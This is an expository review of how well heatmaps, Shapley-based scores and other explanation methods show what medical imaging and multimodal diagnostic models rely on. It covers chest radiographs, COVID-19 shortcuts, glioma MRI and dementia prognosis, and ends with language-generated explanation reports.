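Even a perfectly placed patch shows where the network responded but not what it responded to. Suppose one feature map responds to white opacities and has a weight of 0.5, and another responds to plastic tubes and has a weight of 1. A cell with an opacity response of 2 and a cell with a tube response of 1 both have a weighted value of 1, so they get the same colour. Similarly, a patch at the base of the lung could reflect infected lung, fluid around the lung or collapsed lung, which call for different treatment.

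A heatmap shows which region of a radiograph influenced the network's score, but not how the region's appearance affected it. In a pneumothorax, air has entered the space between the lung and the chest wall. A network might detect it from the thin line at the lung's edge or from the missing blood vessels beyond that line, and the heatmap would mark the same place in both cases. A reader cannot tell from the heatmap which sign the network used, or whether a denser shadow there would raise or lower the score.

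Heatmaps also don't show severity, because display software commonly rescales each one so that its highest value gets the brightest colour. A patient with a predicted risk of 5 per cent can then have as vivid a red patch as a patient at 95 per cent. The size of the patch is no better a guide, because a small lesion can colour a whole cell of the heatmap's grid.

### How well heatmaps locate disease

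Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard, Matthew Lungren of Stanford and Adriel Saporta of New York University led a 2022 study that compared seven heatmap methods with radiologists. Harvard Medical School summarised it in *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time*. The test set held 668 chest radiographs from 500 patients. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding to provide the correct answers, and three others outlined them again to show how closely experts agree. Grad-CAM on a DenseNet121 network generally did best among the automatic methods, so the researchers used it for the main comparison.

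They measured agreement in two ways. Intersection over union divides the area that two outlines share by the total area that they cover. If a heatmap marks the right 25 cm² cell for the 2 cm nodule, the result is only about 0.12, because the nodule covers about 3 cm² of the cell. The hit rate is more lenient. It is the share of heatmaps whose brightest point lies inside the correct outline.

On average, Grad-CAM's overlap was 24 per cent lower than the radiologists' and its hit rate 29 per cent lower. The gap was widest for lung lesions, at 76 per cent for overlap and 66 per cent for hits. Grad-CAM did worst on small findings and those with complicated shapes, as one would expect from a coarse grid (14 by 14 cells in this study). Its hit rate was not reliably higher than the radiologists' for any of the ten findings, but its overlap was higher for atelectasis (collapsed lung) and more than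 double theirs for consolidation, where fluid or pus fills the air spaces of the lung. Experts often disagree about where such diffuse shadows end. Even the radiologists' best average overlap with the correct outlines, for an enlarged heart, was 0.72.

The result for tubes, pacemakers and other devices is harder to explain by coarseness alone. The network was very good at detecting devices, with an AUROC (the probability of ranking a random image with a device above a random image without one) of 0.969. Yet the heatmap's brightest point fell on a device in only 36 per cent of cases.

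Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, added a simple comparison that reflects rather badly on saliency maps. They averaged all the outlines in the training and validation data into one fixed map, which contains no information about the individual patient, and used it for every patient. They also trained networks specifically to locate the disease: a U-Net, which outlines regions, for pneumothorax, and a RetinaNet, which draws boxes, for pneumonia.

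The score was the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect map. Precision is the share of marked pixels that lie inside the lesion, and recall is the share of the lesion's pixels that the map marks.

| Source of the map | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst of eight heatmap methods (smoothed Integrated Gradients) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Same average map for every patient | 0.142 | 0.465 |
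| Best heatmap method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

Only XRAI, which builds on Integrated Gradients and scores whole regions, beat the average map. Grad-CAM was statistically indistinguishable from the average map for pneumothorax and worse for pneumonia. Arun and colleagues therefore recommend a detection or segmentation network for showing clinicians where the disease is. That advice is sound, although training such a network requires outlines drawn by experts, and heatmaps are popular partly because they need none.

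Localisation tests measure a heatmap's plausibility, not its faithfulness, so a low score does not show that the heatmap misreports the model. Many patients with a pneumothorax already have a chest tube, which doctors insert to let the air out. If a network detects the tube instead of the air, a faithful heatmap marks the tube and scores badly, since most of the tube lies outside the outlined area. Saporta's team acknowledge that poor overlap can come from a model that relies on the wrong part of the image, from a heatmap that misrepresents a good model, or from both.

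### Two networks, two heatmaps

Arun and colleagues also trained the same kind of network twice from different random starting points and compared the heatmaps for the same radiographs using the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images and 0 for images with no structure in common. For pneumothorax, two U-Nets scored 0.976. The most repeatable heatmap method, XRAI, scored 0.643, and the least repeatable, SmoothGrad, scored 0.176. For pneumonia, XRAI scored 0.836, higher than the RetinaNet's 0.802.

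*Balancing misclassification errors in image-based inference using problem domain semantics* similarly found that the overlap between the heatmaps' brightest regions and the experts' regions varied substantially across five training runs that differed only in their initial weights. The radiographs came from CheXpert, the collection that Saporta's team used.

Differences between two networks' heatmaps are weaker evidence against the methods than they look, because the networks can be equally accurate while using different parts of the image, and faithful heatmaps should then differ. Arun and colleagues acknowledge that explanations need not be the same across models. But a hospital that receives a retrained version of its software may find that the heatmaps highlight different areas while the diagnoses stay the same, and it will not be able to tell why from the heatmaps alone.

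### Destroying the network to test the heatmap

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, devised a test that needs no expert outlines. If a heatmap explains what a network has learned, it should change when someone destroys what the network has learned. Their procedure was as follows:

1. Compute a heatmap for an image from the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the top layer, the one nearest the output, with random numbers and compute the heatmap again.
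3. Do the same for the next layer down, keeping the layers above it random, and continue until the whole network is random.
4. Compare each new heatmap with the original.

In a second version of the test, they shuffled the training labels and trained a new network to more than 95 per cent accuracy on them. Such a network can only memorise the labels, so it does no better than chance on new images. They point out that if someone assigned diagnoses to CT scans at random and a heatmap stayed the same, it could not have explained anything about the relationship between scan and diagnosis.

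The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their heatmaps barely changed even when every weight was random. Guided Backpropagation discards negative gradients as it works backward through the network, and Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the result by a Grad-CAM map. The heatmaps from both methods resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines objects in any picture without a trained model.

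After the model's weights were randomised, the signs of the Integrated Gradients scores no longer matched the original ones, but a viewer could still make out the photographed bird in the map. This is partly because the method multiplies gradients by the difference between the image and a baseline. Where the two are equal, such as a black pixel against a black baseline, the score is zero whatever the weights are, so the outline of the picture survives. Ribs and heart borders could survive in the same way on a radiograph and make a meaningless map look anatomical.

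Grad-CAM's pass on the randomization test is not clear-cut. When Adebayo and colleagues measured similarity with the structural similarity index on a large network trained on photographs, Grad-CAM's scores stayed near the top, along with those of the two methods that failed. On chest radiographs, Arun and colleagues passed Grad-CAM for both diseases, but they also passed Guided Backpropagation. They used a different standard, which required the heatmap from the fully random network to resemble the original less than two different patients' heatmaps resemble each other. This may be easy to meet because chest radiographs look much alike. XRAI, which located disease best, failed for both diseases. For pneumonia, smoothed Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad located the disease better with random networks than with trained ones.

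Later work gives Grad-CAM further support. *Automatic Childhood Pneumonia Diagnosis Based on Multi-Model Feature Fusion* repeated the layer-by-layer randomisation test on three networks and found that the heatmaps became clearly less similar to the originals. The test also works on transformers, which split an image into patches and exchange information between them. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a transformer designed for patch-level explanations, though not on medical images. The heatmaps after randomisation had little in common with the originals, although one of the two similarity measures showed more resemblance than the other.

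Passing the test shows only that the heatmap depends on the model's weights. *Automatic Childhood Pneumonia Diagnosis* calls its heatmaps reliable, which the test cannot establish. *CSFINet-Based Multimodal MRI Image Segmentation and Survival Prediction* ran the test on brain scans and treats passing as a minimum requirement, not as evidence that the maps identify clinically meaningful structures.

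*Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, by Zhang, Chao and colleagues, describes tests that altered the radiographs instead of the network. For a commercial prototype, the researchers found changes that lowered the area under the curve by 8.6 per cent without affecting the heatmap. Experts identified the altered images correctly less than 44.8 per cent of the time. A radiologist could therefore face a worse prediction with an unchanged heatmap and an apparently unaltered radiograph. Because the alterations were deliberate, the result shows that this failure is possible, but not how often it happens in ordinary use.

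Tests that reveal the image piece by piece have their own problems. In *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging*, the software uncovered the highest-ranked parts of chest radiographs first and tracked how quickly the model's prediction score rose. A random ranking scored 0.683, better than Grad-CAM's 0.594. Guided Integrated Gradients scored highest, at 0.735. The study advises caution with this metric because the results disagreed with a companion metric and with a visual inspection, in which Grad-CAM's maps looked more focused. The disagreement between metrics is a fair reason for caution, but the visual inspection relies on the kind of judgement that Adebayo and colleagues had shown to be misleading.

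### The COVID-19 shortcuts

The strongest case for attribution comes from models reported early in the pandemic to detect COVID-19 on chest radiographs. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt such models with the same kind of network and data as the published ones.

The 408 positive radiographs came from figures in scientific papers and other online sources, while the 112,120 negative ones came from a single American hospital system, the NIH Clinical Center. Any consistent difference between the two collections, even in how the images were labelled or cropped, therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly, and a model could learn it as a shortcut.

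The models did very well on images held out from the same collections but lost half of their predictive performance on radiographs from a region of Spain. DeGrave and colleagues then trained models on the Spanish data, where positive and negative images came from the same region, and these also did badly on the other dataset. Using simpler networks did not close the gap, and neither did counting a Spanish radiograph as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 on it. The latter result made it unlikely that the gap arose just because the two datasets defined the disease differently.

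The earlier evidence showed that something was wrong, but only the heatmaps suggested what it might be. They sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often highlighted the letters for left and right, which had a different style in the two collections. They also highlighted arrows and other annotations, the edges of the image, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart. Radiologists do not routinely look for COVID-19 in these places, and the appearance of some of them depends on how the patient stood or which way the X-rays passed through the body.

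The heatmaps did not prove that the models used the letters, because a bright patch near the shoulder might reflect the letter, the collarbone or the border of the image. DeGrave and colleagues ran two further kinds of experiment. In the first, they trained generative networks to make negative radiographs resemble positive ones, and vice versa. These networks changed the lungs in medically sensible ways, but they also added and removed letters and altered the image borders. The classifiers usually switched their prediction for the altered images, so together the changes covered most of the features the classifiers used.

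In the decisive test, the team swapped the letters between a positive and a negative radiograph and left everything else unchanged. A letter in the style of the positive collection raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and one in the style of the negative collection lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size had a significantly smaller effect. Moving the collarbone region to the top border of the image also raised the odds. Bilodeau and colleagues propose the same remedy for tabular models, which is to change one thing and rerun the model.

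DeGrave and colleagues conclude that explainable AI should be a prerequisite for clinical use. Their best argument is that testing at another hospital can miss a shortcut. For example, if men are more often positive than women at both hospitals, a model that recognises sex from the radiograph will appear to work at both. They trained networks to predict sex and the direction of the X-rays, and found that the networks could also do this at hospitals they had not trained on. It is hard to see how a heatmap could have shown this for sex, which has no single location on the image. Their study supports attribution as one step in a developer's investigation. The developer notices that the model performs worse at other hospitals, uses heatmaps to decide where to look, and then edits an image, with a control, to confirm the cause. A clinician with one patient and one heatmap can do only the second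 of these steps.

The developer's choice of heatmap also matters. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* examined heatmaps for correct positive predictions on radiographs from Leeds. The Grad-CAM maps consistently marked clinically relevant areas, often the lower lungs and the heart borders. Finer gradient-based maps marked similar areas, but also heart-monitor wires, breathing tubes and annotations. Someone who saw only the coarser Grad-CAM maps might have missed these possible shortcuts.

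The faulty COVID-19 models probably did little harm. Hospitals mostly diagnosed the disease with laboratory tests, and DeGrave told Imaging Technology News that clinical use was "rare or nonexistent". But the conditions that produced the shortcuts persist. In *Artificial intelligence for pneumonia diagnosis*, Sruthy and Navamani (2026) reviewed 76 mostly image-based studies from 2023 to 2026 and list inconsistent evaluation and the lack of external validation among the barriers to clinical use.

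### The smallest region that is enough

Some newer methods have a more precise goal than Grad-CAM. They try to find the smallest part of the image that the model needs to reach the same diagnosis. The strict version of this is an abductive explanation, a smallest set of input values that guarantees the model's output whatever the other inputs are.

Suhail, Anand and Sethi (2026), in *Med-CAM*, approximate it for medical images. For each image, they train a small network for a few seconds to produce a mask *m*, which is close to 1 for pixels to keep and 0 for pixels to discard. The training penalises large masks, ragged masks and values between 0 and 1. It also penalises masks that change the diagnosis, the predicted probabilities or the activity in the classifier's layers. To check that the discarded part does not matter, the method fills it with a random background *r*,

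$$\tilde e=m\odot x+(1-m)\odot r$$

where *x* is the original image and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel, and penalises any change in the diagnosis.

Suhail and colleagues tested Med-CAM on skin photographs, breast tissue slides, brain MRI and retinal images, but not on chest radiographs. The classifier for the tissue slides was a vision transformer, a type of network that Grad-CAM was not designed for. Med-CAM's masks have sharp edges, and on skin lesions they look almost like an expert's outline, whereas the Grad-CAM maps spread into hair and healthy skin. The comparison with Grad-CAM consists of example images, so it mostly concerns plausibility.

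Suhail and colleagues describe the masks as "guaranteed to preserve the classifier's original diagnosis", but the method does not guarantee this. A penalty during training makes a changed diagnosis less likely, but does not rule one out for every possible background, as an abductive explanation would. The size of the mask also depends on how heavily the developer weights the penalty on area, and Suhail and colleagues used different weights for skin lesions and tissue slides.

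The masks kept the diagnosis but also raised the classifier's average confidence, from 85 to 96 per cent on the tissue slides and from 75 to 93 per cent on the skin photographs. Either the discarded regions contained evidence against the diagnosis, or the cut-out shape itself pushed the classifier towards it. In the first case, the masks hide such evidence, as Grad-CAM does.

A mask that shows only the smallest region sufficient for a diagnosis could leave out some of the disease on a chest radiograph. If a patient has pneumonia in both lungs and either opacity is enough for the diagnosis, the mask contains only one of them. A clinician might think the other lung is clear.

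Heatmaps are most problematic for normal images. For a healthy brain, Med-CAM marked the outer border and the central tissue, but no small region can guarantee that a scan is normal, because a tumour could lie anywhere outside it. If a classifier still outputs "healthy" when the rest of the image contains random noise, that does not show that it would, or should, do so if the rest contained a tumour.

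## Brain tumour and dementia models that combine several kinds of data

A patient with a suspected brain tumour usually has several MRI sequences, images of the same tissue taken with different scanner settings. T1 images show the anatomy, and T2 images show diseased tissue. T1C is a T1 image taken after an injection of contrast dye, and FLAIR is a T2-type image that suppresses the signal from fluid. An explanation of a model that combines all four should show the doctor which sequence mattered as well as which part of the brain.

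In *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task*, Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2022) tested whether heatmaps can provide this. Their model classified gliomas, a common group of brain tumours, as lower-grade or high-grade, and was right for about 88 per cent of patients in the public BraTS dataset. It took the four MRI sequences as separate channels, like the red, green and blue channels of a photograph, and its first layer added them together with different weights. Grad-CAM uses a much later layer, where the sequences have already merged, so it can produce only one map for all four.

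### Which sequence, and where on it

Five neurosurgical residents and one fellow rated how closely the heatmaps matched their own judgement. They gave some sequences more weight than others. One wrote, "Many of us just look at FLAIR and T1C", and reported spending 90 per cent of their reading time on T1C alone. In another comment, a rater gave 75 points out of 100 to a heatmap that marked the tumour very well on FLAIR, deducting points because it should have prioritised T1C.

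Jin and colleagues turned these two expectations into measurements. The first is modality importance, which applies the Shapley formula with the four sequences as inputs and defines *v(S)* as the model's accuracy on the test patients when every sequence outside *S* is set to zero. To check a heatmap, they summed its positive values on each sequence, ranked the sequences by these sums, and compared that ranking with the ranking by Shapley value. This tests faithfulness because the importance values come from the model, not from the surgeons' preferences.

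The second measure, modality-specific feature importance (MSFI), also takes account of location:

$$\text{MSFI}=\frac{\sum_m\varphi_m\,p_m}{\sum_m\varphi_m}$$

For each sequence *m*, *φ* is its importance and *p* is the share of its heatmap colour that falls inside the tumour outline. Suppose T1C has an importance of 1, FLAIR 0.5 and the other two sequences 0. A heatmap with 60 per cent of its T1C colour and 90 per cent of its FLAIR colour inside the tumour scores (1 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9)/1.5 = 0.70. Swapping the two percentages raises the score to 0.80, because T1C has more weight than FLAIR.

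MSFI, however, calculates the share of a heatmap's colour inside the tumour separately for each sequence. A heatmap's score therefore doesn't fall when most of its colour is on a sequence that the model did not use, and only the ranking test can detect this error.

### Tumours with a known answer

On real scans, nobody knows in advance which pixels a network used. Jin and colleagues therefore added artificial tumours to brain images, making them round for lower grades and irregular for high grades. On the T1C sequence, the shape always matched the grade label. On FLAIR it matched in 70 per cent of cases, and the other two sequences contained no information about the grade.

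A network trained on these images reached 96 per cent accuracy, but it could have learned from either informative sequence, T1C or FLAIR. The researchers therefore tested it on images in which the two sequences contradicted each other. Its accuracy was 99 per cent when only T1C had the right shape and zero when only FLAIR did. The network relied on T1C, so a faithful heatmap should mark the tumour in that sequence.

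These results cover five of the 16 methods. Input × Gradient multiplies each pixel's value by its gradient, and Shapley value sampling estimates Shapley values for image regions from random orderings of those regions.

| Method | Agreement with the model on the ranking of sequences (1 is perfect) | MSFI, artificial tumours | MSFI, real patients | Surgeons' rating (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input × Gradient | 0.87 | 0.23 | 0.51 | 0.1 |
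| Guided Backpropagation | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.6 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.7 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.47 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.2 |
| Grad-CAM | One map for all sequences | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.0 |

Most methods that produce a separate map for each sequence ranked the sequences roughly correctly, although the results varied a lot between patients. They did much worse at marking the right region. No method reached 0.5 on the artificial tumours, where the correct answer was known. SmoothGrad, the surgeons' favourite, was among the least faithful on these tumours. Guided Backpropagation did best, but its maps were among those that barely changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomised the network. The outline of the artificial tumours determined their grade, so a method that behaves like an edge detector may have had an advantage.

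The surgeons' ratings are weak evidence because they cover only two scans, one graded correctly and one wrongly, and the surgeons agreed little with each other (0.16 on a scale where 1 is full agreement).

Jin and colleagues also tested whether a plausible heatmap indicates a correct prediction. For 12 of the 16 methods, the MSFI scores of correct and incorrect predictions differed by more than chance would explain. But the scores overlapped so much that a doctor could not reliably tell from one patient's heatmap whether the prediction was correct. The surgeons' habit of judging a prediction by how plausible its heatmap looked was therefore unreliable.

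In later guidelines, Jin and colleagues extended the evaluation to a second imaging task. They found the 16 methods easy to understand, partly relevant to clinical reasoning and mostly fast enough, but neither truthful nor informative about errors. In the glioma study, Grad-CAM took 0.6 seconds per scan, while Shapley value sampling took 34 minutes.

Grad-CAM has given poor results with more than one network. *A method for brain tumor detection and localization* applied it to six networks, all given the same scan of a meningioma, another kind of brain tumour. The maps for three networks missed the tumour, and a fourth network produced no usable map. These results come from a single scan, so they don't show how often Grad-CAM fails.

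### Thirty-five neurosurgeons with and without heatmaps

The same group, Jin, Fatehi and colleagues, then tested whether the explanations helped. In *Evaluating the clinical utility of artificial intelligence assistance and its explanation* (2024; preprint 2022), 35 neurosurgeons each graded the gliomas in 25 patients, with and without a model that was 88.0 per cent accurate. Seeing the model's prediction improved the surgeons' accuracy, but adding the heatmap left their accuracy almost unchanged, at 88.5 per cent (*p* = 0.35).

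With both the model's answers and its heatmaps, the surgeons were about as accurate as the model alone. If the heatmaps had let them accept the model's correct answers and overrule its mistakes, they should have been more accurate than the model. The study doesn't rule out a small benefit from heatmaps, and it didn't test other kinds of explanation.

Models for diagnosing gliomas appear accurate. *Assessment of the emerging role of AI in diagnosing gliomas using MRI* pooled 25 studies and found that convolutional networks had a sensitivity of 93 per cent and a specificity of 92 per cent. But it describes clinical adoption as in its early stages and warns that studies may selectively report their best models.

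### Two models with the same scores and different advice

Even a perfectly faithful score for each modality can leave out what the clinician needs. The infection model from the first section has an interaction between an opacity on the image and a raised marker in the blood. Compare it with an additive model, which starts at 0.05 and adds 0.30 for each finding:

| Findings present | Risk, model with interaction | Risk, additive model |
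|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| One | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Both | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| SHAP value of each finding when both are present | 0.30 | 0.30 |

For a patient with both findings, the two models give the same risk and the same attributions. Suppose the radiologist, on a second look, decides that the opacity is an artefact caused by a fold of skin. Without the opacity, the risk is 0.15 in the first model and 0.35 in the second. With a treatment threshold of 0.20, the recommendation is to withhold the antibiotic under the first model and to give it under the second.

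A clinician cannot see this difference from a heatmap over the opacity and a bar of 0.30 beside the blood marker. Subtracting the opacity's 0.30 from 0.65 gives 0.35, which is correct for the additive model but more than twice the other model's true output.

In *Rethinking Explainability in the Era of Multimodal AI*, Agarwal (2025) argues that developers should stop relying on separate explanations for each input to a multimodal model. His example is a pneumonia model that takes a chest radiograph and a clinical note. The heatmap marks the lungs and the text display highlights words such as "cough", so a doctor concludes that the image confirmed the diagnosis, even though the output may have depended on the note alone.

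This danger is real, but it differs from the artefact problem and is simpler to remedy. Rerunning the model with a neutral image in place of the radiograph shows whether the model used the radiograph, and one number per modality is enough to report the result. Such a number cannot distinguish the two infection models, because each finding gets 0.30 in both. Telling them apart requires a measure of interaction. Agarwal's proposals include checking how the explanation of one modality changes when another is removed, and whether the explanation captures the modalities' combined predictive power.

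### Measuring the interaction

The usual measure is the Shapley interaction index. It starts from the effect of two inputs together beyond their separate effects,

$$\Delta_{ij}(S)=v(S\cup\{i,j\})-v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S\cup\{j\})+v(S)$$

and averages this over all sets *S* of the other inputs. For the infection model it is 0.65 − 0.15 − 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.40, and for the additive model 0.65 − 0.35 − 0.35 + 0.05 = 0. The measure therefore separates the two models that SHAP cannot.

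Many versions assign half of the interaction, here 0.20, to each input. *MSCR* (2026) subtracts this half from the Shapley value and calls the result the main effect. In the infection model, that leaves 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10, which is what each finding adds on its own. The interaction accounts for 0.40 of the total rise of 0.60, or two thirds.

*MultiSHAP* (Wang and Wang, 2025) calculates the index for every pair of one image patch and one word. With 49 patches and a sentence of text, there are too many sets of patches and words to evaluate them all, so it uses a random sample. With 128 sampled sets, one case took 70 seconds on a laptop. It produces a heatmap for each word, with red where the patch and word reinforce each other and blue where they conflict or repeat the same information.

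In one test, Wang and Wang used a model that diagnoses rare genetic syndromes from photographs of faces. For a patient with Cornelia de Lange syndrome whom the model diagnosed correctly, positive interactions made up 54 per cent of the total and lay over typical features such as the joined eyebrows. For another patient with the syndrome, whom it misdiagnosed, they made up 46 per cent. Wang and Wang suggest that such patterns can reveal errors. The percentage alone can't, because in their examples with everyday photographs one correct answer had 41 per cent positive interactions and one wrong answer had 62 per cent. The text in the medical examples was a diagnostic question, so the method measured how the question combined with the face, not how two kinds of patient data combined.

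MultiSHAP also measures interactions only between pairs of inputs. If a diagnosis requires an opacity, a fever and a raised marker together, MultiSHAP spreads the three-way effect across the pairs. The software hides image patches by blacking them out, so some of the measured interaction may come from the model's response to images unlike any in its training data.

### How much interaction medical models have

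Interactions between modalities may be rare enough in practice that explaining each modality separately is often adequate. Swift, Ye and O'Reilly (2026), in *Quantifying Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Glioma Survival Prediction*, measured these interactions in four models that predict survival from microscope slides of the tumour and the activity of its genes. They used data from 575 patients and needed only four model outputs for each patient because there were two modalities.

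The slides contributed about 40 per cent, the genes about 55 per cent and the interaction only 3 to 5 per cent. The three more accurate models had no more interaction than the weakest one. A design that multiplies the two modalities together reached only 3.7 per cent. Swift and colleagues conclude that separate explanations remain valid for such models. *Multimodal Information Interactions Bottleneck for Multimodal Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) reports a smaller interaction, 1.34 per cent, in a model trained on MIMIC, a collection of hospital records. The interaction was 2.54 per cent after training that rewarded interactions.

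This is good evidence that not every multimodal model depends on complex combinations. There are several reasons not to apply the percentages directly to patients.

Modality importance values depend on how the software fills in a missing modality. In one of the glioma models, the interaction between modalities was 3.0 per cent when the software filled the gap with average values and 12.1 per cent when it used zeros. Jin and colleagues used zeros in their glioma grading study, so their importance values may contain a similar distortion.

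The percentages also depend on the formula, so they are not comparable across studies. Swift and colleagues' published formula divides by the full Shapley values plus the interaction, which counts the interaction twice. For the infection model, it gives 0.20/0.80 = 25 per cent instead of two thirds. Correcting this would roughly double their 4 per cent, but the result would still be small.

The scale of the output matters more for treatment decisions. Swift and colleagues measured interactions in the logarithm of the risk. If each of two findings triples a risk of 0.05, one finding gives 0.15 and both give 0.45. The effects add up on the logarithmic scale, so the interaction is zero. On the probability scale, it is 0.45 − 0.15 − 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.20. Treatment thresholds are probabilities, so a clinician who wants to know how the risk changes without one of the findings still needs the interaction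 on the probability scale.

A small average can hide patients with large interactions. In the weakest glioma model, the interaction averaged 4.8 per cent, with a standard deviation almost as large. Swift and colleagues could not locate interactions within the slides, because that would have required more than 50,000 model runs per patient. But a clinician with one doubtful finding doesn't need the full calculation. Rerunning the model without the opacity gives 0.15 or 0.35 directly, if the software has a sensible way to represent its absence.

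### Credit for a scan the patient never had

Missing data is a routine problem. Positron emission tomography (PET) for amyloid, a protein that accumulates in Alzheimer's disease, is expensive, and many patients decline the lumbar puncture needed to test the fluid around the brain and spinal cord. A model trained on both tests must still make predictions for patients who have had neither. It often substitutes a value for each missing result, and the attribution method then gives that value an attribution score.

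The additive infection model may be used for a patient with an opacity but no blood test. If half of the ward's patients have a raised marker, the software may enter 0.5 for the missing result, which gives a predicted risk of 0.05 + 0.30 + 0.15 = 0.50. If the baseline is a patient with neither finding, the opacity gets 0.30 and the blood test gets 0.15, so a third of the credit goes to a test the patient never had. If the baseline is a patient with average values for both findings, the blood test gets zero.

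In *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis*, Kamalov (2026) measured this effect, which he calls phantom attribution. The model predicted whether people with mild cognitive impairment would develop Alzheimer's dementia within 36 months. It used MRI, amyloid PET, spinal fluid, a genetic test, cognitive tests and demographic data. For 307 people with complete data, he hid every possible combination of the first four and calculated the hidden tests' share of the total absolute attribution.

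| How the software handles a missing test | Share of attribution on missing tests | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Average value plus a flag that the test is missing | 11.7% | 0.897 |
| Leaves the test out of the network's input | 13.1% | 0.895 |
| Learned placeholder | 13.5% | 0.893 |
| Average value | 17.8% | 0.881 |
| Several values estimated from the other data | 22.6% | 0.892 |

These figures are averages over all combinations. With all four tests missing, the share rose to between 28 and 45 per cent. When only one was missing, amyloid PET received the most credit under every strategy. The predictions remained nearly as good as with complete data, so checking accuracy would not have revealed the problem.

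Adding a flag reduced phantom attribution without reducing accuracy, but no strategy removed it. Filling gaps with the average appeared to remove it when Kamalov also used the average as the baseline, but the score was zero only because the substitute and the baseline were identical, as in the infection example. The figures in the table use a sample of real people as the baseline instead.

Kamalov calls phantom attribution unfaithful because an absent test carries no information about the patient. By the usual definition, however, it may be faithful, since the model did compute its output from the substitute value. The error is in the label "amyloid PET", which implies that the patient was scanned. A label such as "assumed value for amyloid PET, not done" would avoid this. Kamalov also suggests that the absence of a test can itself be informative, because who gets scanned varies by site and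 patient. That is true of hospital records, but it explains little here, since he trained the models on people with complete data, and the two strategies that don't substitute a measurement were trained with tests dropped at random.

### Language models that write up the scores

Some developers now give the table of attributions to a language model and ask for a short report. Kamalov cites an intensive-care study in which clinicians preferred the prose, although it contained unsupported statements. Experiments described later address whether such reports change doctors' decisions.

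Kamalov used four language models to generate 51,200 reports from his dementia predictions. Three were small open-weight Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, and the fourth was the proprietary Claude Sonnet 5.5. He tried four kinds of instruction, the strictest of which returned a report for correction if its claims failed an automatic check against the model.

| Instructions | Missing tests reported as missing, Qwen | Claims citing a missing test as evidence, Qwen | Correct on whether a missing test would change the prediction, Qwen | Same, Sonnet 5.5 |
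|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of missing tests | 48% | 2.1% | 39% | 17% |
| Names the missing tests | 88% | 0.1% | 27% | 6% |
| Fixed template | 85% | 0.2% | 41% | 82% |
| Template and automatic check | 84% | 0.2% | 69% | 99.9% |

Naming the missing tests made the Qwen models mention them and almost stop citing them as evidence. It did not help the models judge whether another test would be worth doing, which is the most useful thing such a report could include. The Qwen models wrote far too often that a missing test would change the prediction, and Sonnet 5.5 usually wrote that it would not. Neither had any basis for this, because an attribution table contains no information about how a missing result would affect the prediction.

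The 99.9 per cent figure needs a caveat. The automatic check restored the hidden result and reran the prediction, which was possible because these people had had every test. In a clinic, the missing result is unknown. The software could instead run the prediction with a positive scan and then a negative one, and report both predictions, without needing a language model to guess.

Reports also got the direction of effects wrong, for example by presenting a reassuring result as a risk factor. About 12 to 14 per cent of the Qwen models' statements about direction contradicted the attributions, whatever the instructions. Over half of their reports written without any mention of missing tests contained at least one such error. The automatic check barely helped, because it missed most statements about direction. In a sample of the Qwen models' reports, it identified 120 such statements, while a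 language model used as a judge identified 8,615. Larger models did better. With the template, the smallest Qwen model got 74 per cent of the directions right and the largest got 92 per cent. Sonnet 5.5 made almost no errors.

That last result depends on two judge models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, from the same company as Sonnet 5.5. Kamalov had planned to use human annotators, but the only human check was by a physician, who confirmed 50 annotations drafted by Fable 5.1. The reports cover only 40 people with complete data and 60 with real gaps in their records.

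Instructions can also cause errors. When Kamalov instructed the Qwen models to name missing tests, they sometimes listed an available test as missing, mostly when the data were complete. Using a template with a field that could be filled in as "none" eliminated these errors.

Better writing cannot fully compensate for a misleading table. Kamalov reports that the odds of a report citing a missing test as evidence doubled as phantom attribution rose from 0 to 100 per cent of all attribution. An increase of ten percentage points therefore corresponds to about 7 per cent higher odds.

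### Models that select their own evidence

One way to address these difficulties is to build the explanation into the model. *SMILE* (Yang, Schmatz and colleagues, 2026) does this with a separate selector for each modality. Each selector scores every element of its input, such as a patch of a CT scan or a laboratory value, and passes only a fixed number of the highest-scoring ones to the classifier, which uses them to make its prediction. Training rewards selections that predict the diagnosis and penalises those that retain unnecessary information about the input.

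For predicting severe COVID-19, the selectors kept 30 of the 100 patches in a CT image and 20 of the 81 clinical features. The model was 92.4 per cent accurate, compared with 83.3 per cent for the best earlier method, so interpretability need not reduce accuracy. However, some of the weaker competing methods were no more accurate than classifying every case as mild, which would be correct for 73 per cent of this dataset.

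Yang and colleagues compared the built-in explanations with LIME and SHAP, which they applied to a similar model without selectors. When they kept only the marked parts of the CT image, the model's confidence fell by 30 per cent with the built-in explanation, 36 per cent with LIME and 48 per cent with SHAP. The built-in explanation did best, but a fall of 30 per cent is surprisingly large for a classifier that is supposed to use only the selected patches. Discarded patches may still have some influence, possibly because the selectors rely on a gradual approximation of "keep" and "discard".

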